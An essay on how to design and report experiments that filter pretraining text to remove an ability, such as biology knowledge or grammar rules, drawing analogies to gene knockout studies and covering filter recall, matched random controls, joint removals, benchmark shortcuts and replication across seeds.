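A geneticist who knocks out a gene and sees no effect first has to confirm that the gene's product is missing. Venkatesh and colleagues could confirm this for only 23 of their 34 supposed knockouts. Researchers who filter text can do a similar check by reading a sample. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) did this for two of its four grammar filters. For each, the researchers hand-labelled 100 sentences containing a typical trigger word and compared their labels with the filter's decisions.

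The filter for sentences like "There are few cars" had a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 78 percent. For questions like "Which girls ran?", both figures were 62 percent. Most of the missed sentences were garbled, for example by missing spaces, so the grammar software could not analyse them.

The filter with the higher recall had less effect. Accuracy stayed at 91 percent for "There are few cars" but fell below chance for the questions. The amount of text a filter misses matters more than the share, and sentences with "there are" are so common that missing 22 percent of them may leave plenty for a model to learn from.

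An experimenter can raise recall by filtering more strictly, but that also removes indirect evidence. *DETER* (2026), which studies how to suppress a subject during pretraining, used medicine as a harmless example. Its document filter caught 99 percent of medical documents, with a precision of 45 percent. For every 1,000 medical documents, such a filter removes

990 / 0.45 = 2,200

documents in total, 1,210 of which are not medical. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, 15 percent of the medical documents would have stayed in.

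With the strict setting, anything the model still knows is less likely to come from text the filter missed. But many of the 1,210 other documents are probably about neighbouring subjects, which a model would need to compensate. A low score after such a filter therefore doesn't show whether a model would compensate after a narrower one.

### Comparing with a random removal

A filtered model may do worse simply because it trained on less text, or on a different mixture. Dai and colleagues guard against this with random removals matched for sentence length and word frequency.

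*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows why a random control should remove as many examples as the targeted filter. It tried to predict which of 1,000 fine-tuning examples would make a model misbehave, and removed those. Its first random control deleted about twice as many examples as the filter, so the comparison could not separate the effect of which examples were removed from the effect of how many. A second random control deleted 244 examples, the same number as the filter.

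The targeted filter beat the matched control, which deleted 244 random examples, on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, and did so again when the researchers repeated the prediction. Without the control, they might have credited the filter with an improvement that deleting almost any 244 examples would have produced.

Random removal is also an imperfect comparison because it takes a little from every subject, whereas a filter takes a lot from one, along with that subject's style and vocabulary. Matching the removed text on length and word frequency makes the two removals more alike, but this difference remains.

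### Choosing what fills the gap

After filtering, an experimenter can train on less text, repeat some of what remains or add new text. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total at 550 billion tokens by training on the remaining text slightly more than once. In the version that used a classifier in the final part of training, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed biology terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

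O'Brien later said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless biological knowledge, and that the choice of replacement is easy to overlook. This helps developers but makes compensation harder to detect, because a model that keeps the filtered ability may have learned it from the added text rather than from the data left after filtering.

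Experiments therefore need either to use the same replacement in every model or to keep the filter fixed and vary the replacement on purpose. Nadkarni and colleagues took the first approach, replacing documents with unrelated ones of the same length. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of their two main filters does neither. The version with the approved biology documents did slightly better on general knowledge, but the stricter version had also lost more text, so we can't tell how much the replacement helped.

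### Removing more, in steps

An experiment that tests only one modest removal can miss an effect that a larger removal would reveal. The *Fgf8* embryos, for example, looked normal until the gene's activity fell below about 40 percent. The closest comparable experiment on facts is by Oji and colleagues, who tested three levels of removal.

However, their steps differ in the kind of text removed as well as the amount. The first removes sentences that name both the subject and the answer, and the next removes every sentence about the subject. The extra loss at the second step could come from removing indirect evidence, or from removing direct evidence that the first step missed, such as a sentence that names the subject but words the answer in a way the filter didn't recognise. Removing a growing share of the same kind of text avoids this ambiguity, but it can't show what other kinds of text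 contribute.

### Removing overlapping sources together

Mice have three *Cyclin D* genes, which help cells divide. According to El-Brolosy and Stainier, mice that lack any one of them have minimal defects. When researchers disabled two, the third became more active, and the mice had minor defects only in tissues where it did not. An experiment that removes two sources can therefore still miss compensation from a third.

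Misra and Mahowald's work on "a beautiful five days" is the clearest example of a joint removal from training text. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) instead estimates interactions between whole categories of pretraining text. Code combined with maths or science text improved benchmark scores by more than the sum of their separate contributions. Maths and books together seemed to do worse than their separate contributions implied.

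The paper treats that negative result as interference, but two sources that teach the same things would also give a negative interaction, because the second adds little to the first. The categories are much broader than a filter's target, so the estimates can't show which pages would replace the ones removed.

A made-up example shows what a joint removal adds. Suppose researchers want a model not to learn which month is hottest in each of several hundred cities. The direct evidence is text that states the hottest month, and the indirect evidence is text that only gives clues, such as the dates of school summer holidays. Each test question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent, and scores from repeated training runs on the same text differ by about two percentage points.

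| Text removed | Score | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50 |
| Direct evidence | 71% | 46 |
| Indirect evidence | 73% | 48 |
| Both | 35% | 10 |
| Random text, as much as both | 74% | 49 |

Someone who removed only the direct evidence would see a drop of four points, not much more than the variation between runs, and might conclude that this text hardly mattered. If the two sources worked independently, removing both should leave

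50 × (46/50) × (48/50) ≈ 44

points above guessing, for a score of 69 percent. The actual score is 35 percent. Once the direct evidence is gone, removing the indirect evidence costs another 36 points, and the random removal suggests that only about one of those comes from having less text.

The joint removal also helps rule out missed text as the explanation. If the model had scored 71 percent because the filter overlooked some direct statements, its score should have stayed near 71 percent when the school holiday pages were removed too. This reasoning holds only if those pages contain no direct evidence. If some of them mention "January, our hottest month", the drop could come from losing those statements. Someone therefore also has to read a sample of the indirect evidence to check for direct statements.

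The remaining ten points could come from missed text, a third source or educated guesses, since a city's latitude narrows down the month.

### Deciding what a model learned from the removed text

An average score can hide answers that changed in opposite directions, so *Under the Influence* compared models question by question. For each of four grammatical rules, it trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that showed the rule. It did the same for a set of facts. The grammar models trained on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion or 5.6 billion tokens.

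The researchers counted an answer as learned from the removed text if the full model ranked the correct sentence above every wrong alternative and the filtered model did not. They phrased each fact in three ways, and a fact counted only if the full model was right on all three and the filtered model was wrong on at least one.

Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For facts the full model knew, the researchers removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. They tested more facts with a second pair of models, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the largest grammar models and for both sets of facts.

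| Subject | Questions | Only full model right | Only filtered model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 1,000 | 354 | 103 | 396 |
| Words such as "anymore" | 100 | 33 | 1 | 53 |
| "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 1,000 | 69 | 1 | 912 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 1,000 | 191 | 49 | 396 |
| Facts, main corpus | 601 | 52 | 30 | 61 |
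| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 261 | 158 | 398 |

The third column counts how often an answer met the criterion, and the fourth helps in judging how many of those losses are real. If filtering had only changed answers at random, the two columns would be about equal. For "There are few cars" they are 69 and 1, so nearly all the losses are probably real. For the Wikipedia facts they are 261 and 158, a net loss of 103, so many of the 261 may be due to chance.

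Some of the 158 gains are not due to chance, though. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it correctly answers Prague.

The full Wikipedia model got 659 facts right in all three phrasings, and the filtered model still got 398 of those right, or 60 percent (last column). Blind guessing can't explain this, since it would succeed on a fact less than once in a thousand tries. The result doesn't establish compensation, though, because some direct evidence probably remained in the filtered data. The filter spared sentences about the most common names, and it could miss unusual names for the same thing.

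The criterion also understates how much knowledge survives filtering, because a filtered model that gets a fact right in two of three phrasings counts as not having learned it.

The study mainly tested influence functions, the less compute-intensive way to estimate which text a model learned from. For each answer that met the criterion, the researchers examined the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on the model's preference for the right answer. With the best of three methods, 86 percent of these sentences showed the rule for "There are few cars". The share was about half for "anymore" and for "Which girls ran?", and 30 percent for "himself". For facts, it was at most 35 percent in the main corpus and 26 percent in Wikipedia. A keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time for "himself".

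Many of the other influential sentences were related to the rule. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sentences like this are good candidates for joint removal. Others looked like artifacts of the method, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which may have scored highly because it is short. Dai and colleagues add that influence functions may overlook a group of sentences that matters only when all of them are removed.

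### Tests that hide or mimic compensation

Compensation can show up on one test and not on another. Mouse cells without the gene *Azi1* still grow cilia, the small hairs on many cells, but El-Brolosy and Stainier report no such compensation in sperm tails. The wording and scoring of a test can also make a language model appear to have an ability it lacks, or hide one it has.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Their two main filtered models scored lower, at 40 and 41 percent on the full set. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from random guessing is therefore not enough to isolate knowledge on this test.

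The team made two cleaner versions. For the first, it showed three other language models only the answer options, without the questions. They picked the right option 55, 51 and 50 percent of the time. If their choices had been independent, all three would have been right on about

0.55 × 0.51 × 0.50 ≈ 0.14

of the 1,273 questions, or roughly 180. They were all right on 405, which suggests that they used the same clues. The team dropped those 405 and kept 868. The best of the three would still score about 34 percent on the remaining questions without reading them, so some clues probably survive.

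Dropping the 405 questions may also have discarded some evidence of real knowledge. The stricter filter lowered accuracy on them from 73 to 49 percent. If the models had relied only on clues such as length, removing biology from their training should have made little difference. They probably also used some biology to pick the most plausible option.

The second version hides the answer options, so the team dropped 197 questions that need them, such as those answered by "all of the above", and kept 1,076. This version is less sensitive. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored 52 percent on the 868 questions, against 43 percent for O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, but both scored about 36 percent on the 1,076 questions. The second version could therefore also miss an ability that partly survived filtering.

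The false biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues added to the final part of training show the opposite problem. A language model wrote them by altering the scientific papers that the filter targeted. One version had errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice, while the other had blatant errors, with constant references to school-level cell biology.

On one multiple-choice test, the false documents slightly slowed relearning during hostile fine-tuning. On the other tests they didn't help, and scores rose more often than they fell. The team suspects that the models had only become better at exploiting clues in the questions, but an experimenter who saw only the higher scores could easily have reported compensation.

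Grammar tests can mislead in a similar way. One standard test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Many skateboards also roll" than to "Many skateboards ever roll". A model trained on text without the word "ever" will give the second sentence a lower probability because the word is unfamiliar, not because the model has learned the rule. In *Under the Influence*, filtered models beat unfiltered ones at the three smallest training sizes on the set of tests that includes this one. At 130 million tokens, the filtered models scored 63 percent and the unfiltered models scored 47 percent. The researchers switched to a different test.

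Even on the new test, the result depended on the scoring method. Summing a sentence's word log-probabilities favours shorter sentences, while dividing that sum by length can favour longer ones. For words such as "anymore", filtering cut accuracy from 86 to 54 percent with summing, but only from 99 to 91 percent with division by length. The correct sentence in these pairs tends to be longer because it needs a word such as "not", so summing may miss an ability that survived filtering, and dividing by length may suggest an ability the model lacks.

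### Training more than one model

Geneticists repeat an experiment in different strains because a result from one may not hold in others. Harle and colleagues tested gene pairs in 27 cancer cell lines, and only about 5 percent of the pairs interacted in more than half of the lines.

The simplest counterpart is to train several models that differ only in their random starting weights. Dai and colleagues trained five on the full corpus. Accuracy on the agreement rule in "those horses" had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the five, compared with 2.5 points for the rule in sentences like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer". A two-point drop would therefore be four standard deviations for the first rule but less than one for the second.

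They also matched each filtered model to one of these five in starting weights and sentence order. If removing the indirect evidence were no worse than removing random text, each of the five comparisons would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all five would show more damage from removing the indirect evidence is

0.5^5 = 1/32

or about 3 percent. All five did, for every rule, but no result from five pairs could have been stronger on this test. *Under the Influence* trained one pair per rule at each size and shuffled the text separately for each model, so some of its differences may come from the order of the sentences.

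Varying the size of the model and its training text shows whether the effect of filtering changes with scale. When *Under the Influence* increased the amount of training text and the size of the largest model, the drop caused by filtering shrank from 23 points to 7 for "There are few cars" but grew from 16 to 32 for words such as "anymore". An experimenter who tested only one of these rules could have concluded that scale weakens filtering, or that it strengthens it, depending on the rule.

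Cost limits all of this. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours. A joint removal needs four corpora (complete, without each source, and without both), and three models for each would take

4 × 3 × 15,600 = 187,200

GPU-hours, or about two months on the 128 processors they used. That is before adding random controls or other sizes.

### Putting the text back

If a gene's loss caused a defect, restoring the gene should cure it, which geneticists call a rescue. But a rescue doesn't always return the cell to its original state. Mouse cells without *β-Actin*, a gene for part of the cell's internal skeleton, make more of a related product, *γ-Actin*. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe an experiment in which *γ-Actin* stayed high after *β-Actin* was restored in such cells.

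Yang and colleagues came closest to a rescue experiment on training text when they restored the direct evidence for grammatical rules and trained models again. *DETER* reports a related measure, the number of tokens of medical research text a filtered model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model.

Adding medical text at the end of training is useful for judging a safeguard but harder to interpret as a rescue experiment, because the text isn't mixed in throughout and may not be the same text that the filter removed. A fast recovery could mean that the filter missed some medical text, that the model had compensated by learning from other data, or that the new text was easy to learn from.

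A rescue can confirm that removing the text caused a drop. It can't show why a removal had no effect, because then there is no drop to reverse. A joint removal is more informative in that case.

### What a report should include

O'Brien replied to Jerry Wei's account of filtering at Anthropic with a list of questions it left open. These questions make a good checklist for anyone reporting a filtering experiment.

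| O'Brien's question | Why it matters for compensation |
|---|---|
| How much dangerous ability did the filter remove, and how much neighbouring knowledge? | A large loss of neighbouring knowledge suggests that indirect evidence went too. |
| Was the filter a simple word list, or did it have several stages? | A crude filter may have missed a lot of text. |
| If harmless knowledge suffered, did anyone try to repair it with more training on safe data? | The repair could also bring back the filtered ability. |
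| Did related harmless documents replace the removed ones? | The replacements could teach what the filter was meant to remove. |
| Were the tests textbook questions, or tasks for AI agents designed by experts? | Clues can inflate the first kind of score, and search tools the second. |
| Did the company run these experiments or extrapolate from simpler ones? | Results can change with the size of the model and the subject. |

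O'Brien asked whether filtering works, not specifically why it fails. To detect compensation, a reader would also need the filter's recall on real web pages, the number of models trained and the score that clues alone would give. Most importantly, the reader would need the result of removing the indirect evidence as well. Without it, even full answers to O'Brien's questions may not show whether a model learned the same things from other data or from dangerous text the filter missed.
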